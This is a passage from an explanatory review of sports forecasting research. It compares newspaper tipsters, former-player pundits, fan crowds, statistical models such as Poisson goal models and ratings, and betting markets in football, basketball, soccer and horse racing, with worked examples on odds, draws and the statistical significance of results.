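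The gain from combining systems is also limited, because most of the error in any forecast comes from chance in the game. Suppose chance makes results vary around the true difference between two teams with a standard deviation of 15 points, and two systems each typically misjudge that difference by 5 points. Each system's forecasts will then typically miss by √(15² + 5²), or 15.8 points, close to the 15.9 that Harville reported for his model in 2017. If the two systems' errors are unrelated, averaging their forecasts reduces the 5 points to 3.5, but the typical miss falls only to 15.4. In practice the gain will be smaller, because most systems use the same scores and so share some of their errors.

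Fair and Oster suggested that their results might interest the BCS. Their weights were the best for predicting games, but the BCS also had to persuade the public that the finalists deserved their places.

Fair and Oster found that neither the individual systems nor the best combination of them contained useful information that was not already in the final Las Vegas point spread.

Where Harville's 2017 forecasts differed from the betting market, they were much too confident. For each of 739 games, his model estimated the probability that one of the teams would beat the spread. For the teams it rated more likely to do so, these probabilities averaged 58%, but the teams beat the spread only about 52% of the time, not quite often enough to cover the bookmaker's commission.

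However, Sinkey and Logan (2009), in *Betting Markets and Market Efficiency*, found that the market overpriced favourites in more than 11,000 college games from 1985 to 2003, by enough to make it inefficient economically as well as statistically. Both findings could be true, because if spreads are too generous to underdogs, a bettor can benefit by backing underdogs in general, without consulting any ranking system.

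### Do ratings beat the seeds in the basketball tournament?

From 1985 the men's national basketball tournament had a main field of 64 teams, seeded from 1 to 16 in each of four regions. A team was out after one loss, so it took 63 games to produce a champion. Boulier and Stekler examined the seeds as forecasts in 1999, and several other researchers did so over the next four years. According to Stekler and colleagues, they all found that the better seed won about 70% of the time.

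Many of these games are easy to predict, because the strongest seeds play the weakest first. *NCAA Bracket Prediction Using Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion Analysis* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that seeds become less useful in later rounds. This is partly because most of the weak teams have been eliminated, and partly because a poorly seeded team that is still playing is probably better than its seed suggests. When the four regional winners meet, two opponents may even have the same seed, so picking the better seed gives no forecast.

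Statistical ratings have done slightly better than seeds. According to Stekler and colleagues, Kaplan and Garstka found in 2001 that picking the better seed was slightly more accurate than following the betting market, and that Sagarin's ratings were more accurate than both. In a 2003 study, Harville compared his own statistical method with the seeds and the market for the 2000 tournament. His method picked the most winners, and the seeds and the market did about equally well.

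These results are unusual, since the market has predicted better than both models and experts in most other comparisons. Harville's success in a single tournament is also very weak evidence that his method was better than the market. If two methods disagreed about 13 of the 63 games, one would have to be right in at least 11 of those 13 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Harville found no significant difference between the market and statistical systems in the football bowl games after the 2001 season.

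The 2026 bracket paper cites another exception, a model that combines logistic regression with a Markov chain (a process that moves at random from one state to another). The model uses margins, game locations and strength of schedule, and its developers found it more predictive than the Las Vegas odds and other common rankings. This makes luck a less likely explanation for the basketball results, although researchers have tried a great many models on this tournament.

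These comparisons test models against human judgement only if people decide the seeds. Stekler and colleagues state in a footnote that a formula, the Ratings Percentage Index (RPI), produces them. It adds 25% of a team's winning percentage, 50% of its opponents' and 25% of its opponents' opponents'. A team that wins 80% of its games against average opposition gets 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.575. A team that wins 60% gets a higher rating, 0.580, if its opponents win 60% of their games and its opponents' opponents win 52%. The formula ignores margins of victory and would be a poor proxy for expert opinion.

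But a committee of the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs the tournament, votes on the seeds. The current field has 76 teams, and each member begins by choosing a top eight, according to the NCAA's *Building the brackets*. The members include athletics directors and conference commissioners, who must leave the room when the committee discusses a team they represent. The NCAA describes its present computer rating, the NET, as one of many tools, and says that members also rely on personal observation, conversations with coaches and "subjective opinions".

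These are today's procedures, but a committee also chose the seeds in the earlier studies, with the RPI as an aid. Sagarin's lead over the seeds is therefore a modest win for a model over a group of experts. Because the committee had ratings to consult, the seeds' 70% success rate does not show how well it would have done by judgement alone.

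## Do the findings hold in soccer and other sports?

Most of the evidence so far comes from American football, which is relatively easy to forecast. Nearly every game has a winner, and teams score often enough for the better one to win most of the time. In soccer, goals are scarce and about a quarter of matches are draws. Newspaper tipsters have predicted soccer results less accurately than a rule of always picking the home team. But two former players who forecast for British broadcasters have roughly matched a statistical model.

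### Few goals and many draws

Reade and colleagues studied 760 Premier League matches from the 2016–17 and 2017–18 seasons. The matches averaged 2.73 goals, so a single penalty or deflection often decides the result. More than 10% of goals are scored in the last five minutes, so this can happen very late.

Draws are hard to predict because their probability changes little from one match to the next. According to eightyfivepoints' *How are Lawrenson and Merson beating the market?* (2017), bookmakers rarely offer decimal odds (the total payout on a winning £1 bet) below 3.0 or above 5.0 on a draw, a range that corresponds to probabilities between 20% and 33%. Reade and colleagues cite several studies in which the odds contained little information about which matches would be drawn. They call the draw a residual outcome because its probability is what is left over once a forecaster has allowed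 for the strength of the two teams.

### From expected goals to a forecast

The Poisson goal model, a simple version of which produced Spiegelhalter's forecast for Hull City against Manchester United, shows why this happens. If a team's expected number of goals is λ, the probability that it scores exactly k goals is

λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1).

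Suppose the model predicts an average of 1.5 goals for the home team and 1.1 for the visitors. The home team's chance of scoring exactly once is 1.5 × e^(−1.5), or 33.5%, and the visitors' chance is 1.1 × e^(−1.1), or 36.6%. If the two totals are independent, the chance of a 1–1 draw is 0.335 × 0.366, or 12.3%. The same method gives the chances of the other scores.

| | Visitors 0 | Visitors 1 | Visitors 2 | Visitors 3 |
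|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home 0 | 7.4% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Home 1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Home 2 | 8.4% | 9.2% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| Home 3 | 4.2% | 4.6% | 2.5% | 0.9% |

In the remaining 9% of cases, at least one team scores four or more goals. Adding up the probabilities of all the scores gives the home team a 46% chance of winning and the visitors a 28% chance, with a 26% chance of a draw. This is very close to the typical split in English soccer.

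The most likely score in this match is 1–1, but a draw is the least likely of the three results because wins are spread over many more scores than draws are. Even if the teams were equal, with no home advantage, and shared the 2.73 expected goals, each would have a 37% chance of winning, and the chance of a draw would be 26%. For a draw to be the most likely result between equal teams, their combined expected goals would have to be below about 1.8, which is very low for the Premier League. A mismatch doesn't change the chance of a draw much either. If the home team is expected to score 2.0 goals and the away team 0.8, the home team wins 65% of the time and 20% of matches are still draws.

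A forecaster who wants to get the most results right should almost never pick a draw, even though a quarter of matches end in one.

The Poisson distribution fits soccer fairly well. It implies that the variance of the number of goals equals the average, and in the 760 matches the variance was 2.78 and the average 2.73. The assumption that the two teams' scores are independent is more doubtful, because both teams play in the same conditions and respond to each other's goals. Reade and colleagues used a bivariate Poisson model, which allows for this by adding the same random count to both teams' scores. If 0.1 of each team's expected goals in the example comes from this shared count, the chance of a draw rises from 26% to 27%.

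Besides past scores, their model uses league positions, recent form and Elo ratings. It also accounts for factors such as whether a team has just played in a European competition and may be tired. They re-estimated it before each round of matches, using the previous year's results.

### Newspaper tipsters and the home-team rule

Peter Pope and David Peel studied British newspaper tipsters in 1989, as did David Forrest and Robert Simmons in 2000. According to Stekler and colleagues, both studies found that the tips had little value and that the tipsters misused public information. Forrest and Simmons's tipsters did better than random guessing but tended to be right less often than the rule of always picking the home team. They ignored readily available information and seemed mostly to share the same knowledge. Only one of the three tipsters added useful information beyond the teams' public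 form.

In another paper called *Sports Forecasting* (2009), Martin Spann and Bernd Skiera measured how far tipsters fell short of bookmakers' odds and a prediction market, where people trade contracts whose value depends on the result. They used three seasons of the top German league, from 1999 to 2002. Graham Kendall, who reviews scientific papers on his blog, gives the success rates for the 678 matches that all the methods forecast.

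| Forecaster | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 54.3% |
| Bookmakers' odds | 53.7% |
| Always pick the home team | 50.9% |
| Newspaper tipsters | 42.6% |
| Random picks | 38.0% |

The tipsters trailed the home-team rule by 8 percentage points, a gap too large to blame on luck. Even if one had been right and the other wrong in every one of the 678 matches, the gap's standard error would be only √678/678, or 3.8 percentage points.

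One likely reason is that the tipsters varied their picks too much. Someone who knows nothing about the teams but picks home wins, draws and away wins about as often as they occur will be right about 38% of the time (0.51² + 0.245² + 0.245²), the same as the random picks in the table. Picking the home team every time raises this to 51% without any more knowledge. A newspaper column that tipped only home wins would be dull, but a tipster who adds a few draws and away wins has to know enough about the teams to make up for the lost accuracy.

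The tipsters would also have lost a little money even without a bookmaker's commission, while backing every home team would have returned 12%. But the state-owned German bookmaker took a 25% commission, so none of the methods would have made money consistently.

This result is worse for experts than the tie in American football. Spann and Skiera did not test a statistical model, but Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005), in *Odds-setters as forecasters*, found that English bookmakers forecast about as well as a detailed model. A good model would therefore probably have beaten these tipsters too.

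### Exact scores and the choice of measure

The experts in the study by Reade and colleagues did much better. Mark Lawrenson, the BBC pundit who competed with Spiegelhalter's model in 2009, and Paul Merson of Sky Sports are both former players who publish a prediction of the exact score for every Premier League match. Lawrenson told the researchers how he makes his predictions, and they report that he takes the job seriously and makes them himself.

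To compare their model's picks with human picks, Reade and colleagues turned its probabilities into a single score for each match in three ways. The simplest is to take the most likely score, which is 1–1 in the worked example. The second is to find the most likely result and then the most likely score with that result, which gives a home win and 1–0 in the example. The third is like the second but picks a draw when the three results are almost equally likely, for instance at 35%, 33% and 32%.

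These totals for the two seasons are calculated from the published percentages. The betting returns assume an equal bet on every predicted result, at the best odds any bookmaker offered.

| Forecaster | Correct results out of 760 | Correct scores | Points under the BBC's rule | Betting return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merson | 417 | 69 | 6,240 | 9% |
| Model, most likely result first | 414 | 88 | 6,780 | 6% |
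| Lawrenson | 407 | 92 | 6,830 | 12% |
| Model, draw if close | 391 | 89 | 6,580 | 1% |
| Always pick the home team | 360 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Model, most likely score | 355 | 83 | 6,040 | 1% |

Merson was the best at picking results but the worst at picking scores. Lawrenson did worse than the better version of the model on results but beat it on every other measure. The contest between the pundits and the model seems to have been a draw, since most of these gaps are small enough to be luck. Merson and the model were three results apart over two seasons, and Lawrenson led the model by four exact scores. Luck alone would typically move the return on 760 bets by four or five percentage points, and both men did much better in the first season than in the second.

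The model's three rows are based on identical probabilities, so they show how much the measure matters. The BBC gives 10 points for a correct result and 40 for a correct score. In the worked example, a forecast of 1–1 earns an average of 10 × 0.26 + 30 × 0.123, or about 6.3 points, and a forecast of 1–0 earns 10 × 0.46 + 30 × 0.111, or about 8 points. The better forecast is therefore 1–0 under the BBC's rule, but 1–1 if only exact scores count. Sky's competition gives 5 points for an exact score and 2 for a correct result, so exact scores count for relatively less. Merson ranked better under Sky's rule than under the BBC's, while Lawrenson ranked better under the BBC's. Reade and colleagues think each man may have been choosing forecasts to suit his own broadcaster's rule, although they describe the evidence as vague.

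Picking draws is the clearest case of a choice that is good on one measure and bad on another. Eightyfivepoints found that Lawrenson and Merson were each right 52% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time when they picked a draw. The other two results together had a 66% chance in those matches, so if either team had more than a 34% chance of winning, picking it would have been right more often than picking the draw. The model also got 23 fewer results right when it picked draws in close matches.

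Those draw picks could lower the pundits' success rate and still make money for a bettor. At odds of 3.0, about the lowest usually available, being right 34% of the time returns £102 for every £100 staked, and at 3.5 it returns £119. The pundits also seem to have had some skill at finding draws. In eightyfivepoints' *Pundit Consensus Forecasts* (2017), the two men agreed on a draw in 111 of 1,101 matches, so each must have picked at least that many. If draws occur 25% of the time, being right on 34% of 111 picks is about two standard errors better than chance. Some of that advantage probably comes from choosing evenly matched teams.

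Reade and colleagues used the encompassing test to compare the pundits' picks with probabilities. The bookmakers' odds added nothing significant to the model's probabilities, but Lawrenson's picks did. The scores he picked came up more often than the model's probabilities implied, an effect 5.8 times its standard error. Merson's picks had a weaker effect, 2.2 times its standard error, which was below the strict threshold of 3.8 that the researchers had set because the sample was so large.

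Lawrenson wasn't clearly ahead of the model, but a forecaster who had both his knowledge and the model would have done better than one who had only the model. The evidence for this is stronger because the model tended to give its own favourite score too high a probability. If it had underrated common scores instead, any forecaster who named them could have seemed to add information. The New York Times editor, by contrast, added nothing detectable to the power scores.

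### Do pundits know more than fans?

*Expert performance and crowd wisdom* (Butler, Butler and Eakins, 2020) compared nearly 3,500 predictions by nine former professionals working as pundits for Sky, BT and the BBC with 32 million predictions by users of Superbru, a website where fans compete to forecast scores. The pundits' predictions covered the three Premier League seasons from 2014 to 2017.

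The pundits predicted results better than the fans did. In an Irish Examiner article, *Do football pundits know their Arsenal from their elbow?*, the economists say this is because the fans picked draws far less often than they occur. Betting on the pundits' picks would have made a small profit, while betting on the fans' picks would have lost money. Neither group could beat the bookmakers on exact scores. Both expected too many goals and rarely picked 0–0, which is the score in about one match in ten.

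Draws are usually poor picks for anyone who wants a high success rate, so the fans' preference for picking winners doesn't by itself explain why they did worse. The pundits must have picked draws in the right matches or been better at picking winners.

Beating ordinary fans is also a weak test of expertise. Reade and colleagues had the records of 50 randomly chosen Superbru users from the 2016–17 season, who were right 50.8% of the time on average. Always picking the home team would have been right 49.2% of the time. Merson was right 57.9% of the time, 7 points better than the average fan, but the better version of the model was also 6 points better. The next season's sample included only fans who had forecast every match, and Merson's lead over them was 2.4 points and Lawrenson's was 1.1. A pundit who beats the public knows something about soccer, but most of what he knows may already be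 in the league table, which a model can use.

The fans' combined forecasts were much more accurate than the typical fan's. Hutch_James (2017), a contributor to the website Fantasy Football Scout, worked out the Superbru crowd's forecasts for the whole 2016–17 season from about 11 million predictions. The crowd was right in 221 of the 380 matches, against 220 for Merson, 216 for the model, 215 for Lawrenson and about 193 for the typical fan. As with the NFL experts of 2017, combining the picks removed many of the individuals' mistakes. The crowd's lead over Merson, the model and Lawrenson is far too small to show that it was the better forecaster.

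Butler and colleagues found partial support for the idea that the crowd is the most accurate forecaster, although its picks lost money. This could happen if the crowd almost never picks a draw, because it would then often be right, but mostly about favourites, which pay little. But Brown and Reade (2019), in *The wisdom of amateur crowds*, studied tips posted by amateurs on the website Oddsportal and found that betting with the majority returned an average of 1.3% over 68,339 events. Selecting the users with the most experience or the best records did not improve the forecasts.

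Patric Andersson, Jan Edman and Mattias Ekman asked people who knew soccer well to predict the 2002 World Cup. Stekler and colleagues report that these predictions were no better than chance. But they argue that the participants, though familiar with the sport, were not "real" experts, so the study doesn't contradict the results for former professionals.

Chance is also hard to rule out in a World Cup because there are so few matches. The 2002 tournament had 64, which gives a success rate near 50% a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The pundits' three league seasons had about 18 times as many matches.

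### Forecasting a whole season

Statistical models and pundits both have a poor record of predicting the final league table. Sportingintelligence compared forecasts of the 2014–15 Premier League table with a naive forecast. Only 3 of the 28 statistical models and 2 of the 18 journalists beat it, about one in nine of each group, and none of the 10 fans did. Two of the four sets of betting odds beat the naive forecast, and on average the odds matched it.

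These comparisons contain even less evidence than a World Cup, because a season produces only one table. If one famous club collapses, nearly every forecast becomes less accurate, and the naive forecast may look good or bad because of that one club. In *Consensus, diversity, and the wisdom of the crowd*, Allen and Webber (2025) compared a crowd's predictions of the final table in two consecutive seasons with those of pundits, blogs and the betting odds. Their results led them to question the wisdom of the crowd, and their measures of its error and diversity changed from one season to the next.

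A good record over a single season can easily suggest special knowledge. In *Can deep football knowledge guarantee betting success?*, Kashnitsky checked 259 predictions for the 2025–26 season of La Liga, Spain's top division, by three Russian pundits who discuss the league every week. Two of them won 44% of their bets and roughly broke even. One pundit, Vadim Lukomskiy, was right in 14 of the 21 predictions involving Villarreal. A forecaster with a 44% success rate would do that well about 3% of the time. But three pundits and 20 teams give 60 such records, and about two of them should be that good by luck.

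### Basketball, baseball, Australian football and horse racing

*A Model for Predicting the Outcomes of Basketball Games* (Heit, Price and Bower, 1994) tested how much an expert's extra information helped in forecasting professional basketball. Students predicted the winners and margins of real games from the 1989–90 season. The psychologists disguised the teams with names such as the Piranhas and the Vipers, so the students could learn about them only from the results, which they saw after each prediction. One group of 25 students predicted 78 games from one division, and another group of 25 predicted 70 games from a second division.

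The researchers also built a simple model of how the students learned. Every team starts with a strength of zero, and after each game

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (actual margin − predicted margin)

where the predicted margin is the difference between the two teams' strengths, plus a home advantage in the second experiment. The formula resembles Elo, but the learning rate falls as the season goes on. For the first group it started at about 0.08, so a team that won its opening game by 10 points gained 0.8. By the fortieth game, a result 10 points better than expected added only 0.3.

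The experts were the professionals who set a betting line that newspapers printed on the morning of the game. They knew the real teams and players, and the results of about 55 other games for each team in the first division. Heit and colleagues compared all three forecasts in the second half of the season, after the students had had time to learn.

| Forecaster | Wrong winners, first division (38 games) | Wrong winners, second division (34 games) | Average error in points, first and second divisions |
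|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper line | 10 | 7 | 9.4 and 6.4 |
| Simple model | 8 | 10 | 9.1 and 6.7 |
| Average of 25 students | 10 | 12 | 9.9 and 7.1 |

Over both divisions, the professionals were wrong 17 times, the model 18 times and the students 22 times. With only 72 games, even the gap of five between the professionals and the students could easily be luck. The professionals' extra information made little difference here, though a longer test might have shown a benefit.

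The students' result depends on averaging their forecasts. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual margin in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second, but the correlations for individual students averaged only 0.18 and 0.25. The model was a kind of bootstrapping model, because the researchers chose its settings to match the students' average predictions rather than the results of the games. It forecast slightly better than the students did, as such models usually do.

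Stekler and colleagues describe a 1994 study in which Smyth and Smyth compared experts' preseason baseball predictions with a ranking of the teams by payroll, a very crude rule that uses no past scores. The experts did better than random guesses, but not significantly better or worse than the payroll ranking. The ranking itself partly reflects expert judgement, though, because a club pays a player more when its own scouts and managers think he is good.

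*Modelling the Behaviour and Performance of Australian Football Tipsters* also tested the five Melbourne newspaper tipsters mentioned earlier against simple standards and a logit model, which is closely related to the probit model. Most of the tipsters met the simple standards, doing better than the British and German tipsters did against the home-team rule. But they still failed to make full use of public information.

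Horse racing has the longest tradition of professional tipping, and its experts face a harder task because a race may have ten or more runners. In a 1979 study by Stephen Figlewski, which Stekler and colleagues summarise, professional handicappers' picks won 28.7% of the time and the betting favourites won 29.4%. Both rates are far better than picking a horse at random. But adding the handicappers' picks to the odds did not significantly improve the forecasts, which suggests that bettors already knew most of what the handicappers knew.

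*A Case Study on the Informational Efficiency of Markets* (1998) reports a similar order of accuracy for Australian racing. The study found that a consensus of opinions predicted winners better than individual opinions did, and that starting odds predicted them better than earlier information did.

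## Why does the betting market usually beat both experts and models?

In most comparisons, the betting market has forecast better than both sportswriters and published ratings. A betting price can reflect anything that any bookmaker or bettor knows up to the start of the game, and people who misjudge the game lose money. This explains why prices can be accurate, but not whether the knowledge behind them comes from a few bookmakers or from the betting public. Either group could be relying on judgement or on models.

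### How bookmakers set and move a line

A bookmaker announces an opening spread for an NFL game several days ahead. Boulier and Stekler describe a group of football experts who work with the Las Vegas oddsmakers and choose this number by judgement, though they could also consult ratings. Once betting starts, the bookmaker may move the spread in response to news or heavy betting on one team. Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert (2022) explain in *Efficient Spread Betting Markets* that each bettor keeps the spread quoted at the time of the bet, so a later move affects only later bettors.

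Suppose the home team opens as a 3-point favourite and its quarterback then misses practice. Bettors who hear about it back the visitors, and the bookmaker lowers the spread to 2 points to attract bets on the home team. Anyone who sees the new spread can tell that the home team's chances have fallen, even without knowing why.

Most line moves are small. Levitt (2002) found in *How Do Markets Function?* that NFL spreads changed an average of 1.4 times in the five days before a game, usually by half a point. Tuesday's spread was within one point of Sunday's closing line in 90% of games.

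### How prices become probabilities

People can also bet on which team will win, at odds that American bookmakers call the moneyline. *Predictability in Major League Sports* gives an example from December 2025, when a bookmaker quoted +165 for the Los Angeles Chargers and −200 for the Kansas City Chiefs. A $100 bet on the Chargers would win $165, and a $200 bet on the Chiefs would win $100.

A bet on the Chargers breaks even if they win 100/(100 + 165), or 37.7%, of the time. A bet on the Chiefs breaks even at 200/(200 + 100), or 66.7%. These add up to 104.4%, and the extra 4.4% is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each figure by 1.044 removes the margin and gives the Chargers a 36% chance and the Chiefs 64%. This method assumes that the bookmaker inflates both figures in the same proportion.

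A point spread also implies a probability that the favourite will win. Everson (2007) compared the spread with the actual margin in 768 NFL games and found that the differences followed a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 13 points. A 7-point favourite therefore wins if it falls short of the spread by less than 7 points, or 7/13 of a standard deviation, which happens about 70% of the time. For a 3-point favourite, the figure is 59%.

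### Do bookmakers or bettors make the price accurate?

According to the traditional account, which Paul and Weinbach (2008) trace to Pankoff, bookmakers set the spread so that equal money is bet on each team. The losers' stakes then cover the winners' profits, and the bookmaker keeps the commission whichever team wins. If this is right, the spread is a forecast of what bettors think, and it predicts games well only because bettors are right on average.

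Levitt tested this account with a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001 NFL season. The 285 contestants each paid $250 to enter and picked five games a week against the spread, making nearly 20,000 picks in all. In the median game, almost two-thirds of the picks were on the same team. Visiting favourites were especially popular, drawing 68% of the picks in their games. A bookmaker who wanted to balance the bets could have anticipated this and made visiting favourites give up more points.

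Levitt argues that bookmakers leave the bets unbalanced because it is more profitable. If a share f of the money is on the favourite, which beats the spread with probability p, the share of the money on the losing side is

f(1 − p) + (1 − f)p

If favourites beat the spread half the time, half the money bet loses on average, and the bookmaker earns an average of 50 cents on each $11 bet. Suppose bettors like favourites enough to put 63% of the money on them even when the bookmaker sets a spread they beat only 48% of the time. The share of money that loses then rises to 50.5%, and the average profit rises to 61 cents. The bookmaker may lose heavily on one game, but the risk of an overall loss over a season of about 250 games is small.

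This works only if bookmakers can judge a team's chances better than their customers can. In the contest, bettors who did well early in the season did no better than the others later. Levitt concluded that the bookmakers were at least as good at predicting games as the best of these bettors. If he is right, the accuracy of the NFL line comes mostly from a small group of expert oddsmakers.

The contest is weaker evidence about bettors than about bookmakers' prices. It counted people rather than dollars, and Levitt acknowledges that a few rich bettors outside the sample could have been betting against the majority. Each contestant also made at most 85 picks, a number at which luck alone gives the success rate a standard error of 5.4 percentage points, so the test could have missed some contestants who were good enough to make a profit.

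Basketball provides better evidence that bettors improve the line. Gandar, Dare and colleagues (1998), in *Informed Traders and Price Variations in the Betting Market for Professional Basketball*, found that closing lines predicted games significantly better than opening lines did. During betting, the lines moved in proportion to the biases in the opening lines, and far enough to remove them. Basketball lines open and close on the same day, and Stekler and colleagues argue that little news is likely to emerge in those few hours. The improvement therefore probably came from bettors who knew something the bookmakers had missed. Gandar, Zuber and Dare (2000) found the same improvement in lines on total points.

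Football bettors seem to have less to correct. Suppose closing lines typically miss the result by 13 points, and Tuesday's line has an additional 1-point error that betting removes by Sunday. Tuesday's line would then typically miss by √(13² + 1²), or 13.04 points, making it almost as accurate as the closing line. However, bettors may already have corrected some of the error in the opening line before Tuesday.

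### When bookmakers forecast without help from bettors

English soccer is a clearer test of the bookmakers themselves. According to Stekler and colleagues, soccer bookmakers set their odds at the beginning of the week and did not change them, so that week's bettors could not influence the forecast. Forrest and colleagues compared such odds with a statistical model in nearly 10,000 matches from the 1998–99 season to the 2002–03 season. The model used 15 seasons of results and details such as whether a team was still in the FA Cup, the main knockout competition.

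The model and the bookmakers were about equally accurate overall, but Kendall, summarising the study, reports that the model did better in the early seasons and the bookmakers did better by the end. Adding the odds to the model improved its forecasts, so the bookmakers had information that the model lacked. In the earlier study by Forrest and Simmons, adding the newspaper tipsters' picks to a model had mostly failed to improve its forecasts.

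Forrest and colleagues link the improvement to growing competition among bookmakers, which made mistakes more expensive. Five seasons are too few to prove that competition was the cause, since the bookmakers may also have gained better data or models.

The bookmakers matched the model's accuracy, but the model contained information that the odds lacked. Betting on results at random would have lost about 12%, while betting on whichever result the model rated the best value would have lost only 0.2%. Stekler and colleagues cite four other soccer studies in which models contained information missing from the odds.

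### How large is the market's lead in different sports?

Hal Stern's 1997 comparison covered basketball and baseball as well as the NFL, and *Predictability in Major League Sports* repeats it with more recent seasons. The table shows the share of winners each method picked. Stern's model is least squares fitted to scores, and the later paper's is the Bradley–Terry model, tested on the second half of each season.

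| League | Seasons | Home team | Model | Betting odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | 1988–1993 | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| NFL | 2009–2025 | 55% | 63% | 69% |
| Professional basketball | 1985–1986 | 66% | 70% | 71% |
| Professional basketball | 2009–2025 | 57% | 65% | 69% |
| Major league baseball | 1986 | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Major league baseball | 2009–2025 | 54% | 57% | 59% |
| Professional ice hockey | 2009–2025 | 54% | 58% | 60% |

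The odds come first in every row except baseball in 1986, for which Stern had only one season of data from one of the two major leagues. A one-point gap in a sample of that size could easily be luck. In the newer study, with more than 19,000 baseball games, the odds were ahead by two points.

The recent gaps are larger partly because the Bradley–Terry model, which ignores winning margins, predicts less accurately than Stern's ratings. In baseball and hockey the gaps are small because results are hard to predict by any method. Even the betting odds had a Brier score of 0.239 in baseball, not much better than the 0.250 from giving every team a 50% chance.

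### Is the market a form of judgement or a model?

Boulier and Stekler suggest that the betting market may be the best measure of judgement, because it combines the opinions of many well-informed people. If they are right, judgement beat the statistical model in their own study, and the newspaper editor they studied was a poor example of it. The general claim that formulas match or beat experts would then be wrong for professional football, at least when the experts are a group with money at stake.

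But some bettors use formulas. Zuber's group built their regression to bet against the spread, and *Predictability in Major League Sports* mentions the growing sophistication of bookmakers and professional bettors. If bettors with good models correct the line whenever it is wrong, the line partly reflects those models' forecasts. The market's lead over the newspaper's power scores would then mainly show that good models beat simple ones, and its lead over sportswriters would be further evidence that formulas beat expert judgement.

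The betting market's success rate cannot show whether its forecasts come from expert judgement or statistical models, because a 7-point spread is equally accurate whether an oddsmaker chose it by instinct or a computer calculated it. Encompassing tests cannot show this either. Fair and Oster found that college ranking systems added nothing to the point spread. That could happen because bettors used the rankings, or because oddsmakers who never looked at them had noticed the same strengths and weaknesses in the teams.

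The betting market has not clearly become more accurate as computers and data have become cheap, though it should have if models were the main source of its accuracy. Its favourites won 72% of NFL games in the 1970s seasons Harville studied, 67% in those Stern studied and 69% in the recent ones. The growth of legal betting in the United States, where the amount staked rose from $6.6 billion in 2018 to more than $165 billion in 2025, has had no obvious effect either.

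However, the games may have become harder to predict. Between the seasons Stern studied and the recent ones, the home team's win rate fell from 58% to 55% in the NFL and from 66% to 57% in basketball. Home advantage now makes fewer winners easy to pick, but the market's success rate has stayed roughly steady, so the market may have improved.

Better evidence would have to come from studying how the forecasts are made. For example, researchers could ask oddsmakers to set lines with and without access to ratings, or examine the methods of bettors who win consistently.

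### Do markets beat a simple average of opinions?

If the market's advantage comes from combining many people's knowledge, averaging their opinions might work just as well. *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2005) tested this on 210 NFL games from the 2003 season. The opinions came from an online contest in which 1,966 people could state each team's probability of winning. The contest scored the forecasts with a version of the Brier score and gave prizes to the leaders.

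For comparison, the researchers used two prediction markets. Traders on TradeSports used real money, while those on NewsFutures used play money that they could spend on a few prizes. A contract paid 100 if a given team won, so a price of 64 meant a 64% chance. The researchers took the last price before noon on game day, the contest's deadline, so that neither side had later news.

| Forecast | Winners picked out of 210 | Brier score |
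|---|---|---|
| Average of all contestants | 144 | 0.217 |
| NewsFutures, play money | 142 | 0.211 |
| TradeSports, real money | 137 | 0.212 |

The average opinion picked slightly more winners, and the markets had slightly better Brier scores, but none of the differences was statistically significant. An earlier study of the same contest found the markets significantly better, but it counted every missing forecast as 50%, which pulled the average towards 50%. Chen and colleagues left out missing forecasts.

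However, their significance test seems to have been weak, because it apparently shuffled the two methods' forecasts without pairing those for the same game. Much of the variation in the scores came from upsets that worsened every method's score, and this could have hidden a small but consistent lead for the markets.

Many contestants would have scored better by saying "50%" for every game, but including them did not make the average worse. Giving more weight to people with better past scores did not improve it. This suggests that much of the market's lead over a typical sportswriter comes from combining many people's forecasts, and that betting real money is not essential. However, the contestants could look up the betting line before answering, so some of their average's accuracy may have come from the market.

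Even a large crowd can share a mistake. Chance's *Optimism and the Occult Octopus* examined the combined picks of about 570,000 people who played a Yahoo! prediction game during the 2010 soccer World Cup. Their most popular pick was right in 33 of the 64 matches, compared with 36 for a simple rule based on the official world rankings. The three-match difference could be luck, but the crowd was clearly too optimistic about the teams it favoured. It expected them to outscore their opponents by an average of 1.07 goals, but the actual average was 0.45.

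### The favourite–longshot bias

Bettors in a market can also share mistakes. The best known is the favourite–longshot bias, in which bettors stake too much on unlikely winners and too little on favourites. Odds of 50 to 1 imply a chance of 1/51, or about 2%. If horses at those odds win only 1% of their races, the odds imply about twice their real chance, and people who back them lose about half their money on average.

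According to Stekler and colleagues, most studies of American horse racing have found this bias, but it does not appear in Hong Kong or Japan. Baseball may have had a slight bias in the opposite direction. *Predictability in Major League Sports* found neither bias in the four American leagues from 2009 to 2025, where the probabilities implied by the odds were close to the actual frequencies.

The type of bet can matter as much as the sport. The University of Reading's *New journal article betting markets for English Premier League results and scorelines* reports that James Reade, Carl Singleton and Leighton Vaughan Williams found the bias in odds on exact scores but not generally in odds on match results. A standard goal model also gave better probabilities for exact scores than the bookmakers' odds did. Every exact score is a long shot, so the bias should distort these odds the most, and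 a model has its best chance of beating the market here.

### Can a line be wrong without being beatable?

A betting line can be inaccurate and still be impossible to profit from, because the bookmaker takes a commission. If NFL results vary around the best possible forecast with a standard deviation of 13 points, a bettor who knows that forecast has a 52.4% chance of winning against a spread that is wrong by 0.8 points, which is only enough to break even. Every spread could be wrong by half a point, and a bettor with the best possible forecasts would still lose money.

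Levitt's longer-term figures show how narrow the opportunities are. From 1980 to 2001, visiting favourites beat the spread in only 46.7% of 1,483 games. Always betting on their opponents would have won 53.3% of the time and made a small profit. But that win rate is less than one standard error above the break-even rate, so the profit could easily have been luck.

Vandenbruaene and colleagues reviewed 628 tests of simple rules like this one, from more than 40 years of research. At the usual 5% standard, about 31 of 628 worthless rules would appear to work. They therefore recommend requiring a result to be three standard errors from chance instead of about two, and no rule was significantly profitable by that standard. Profits also tended to be smaller in larger samples, as expected if most were luck. However, the stricter standard also makes a small but genuine opportunity harder to recognise.

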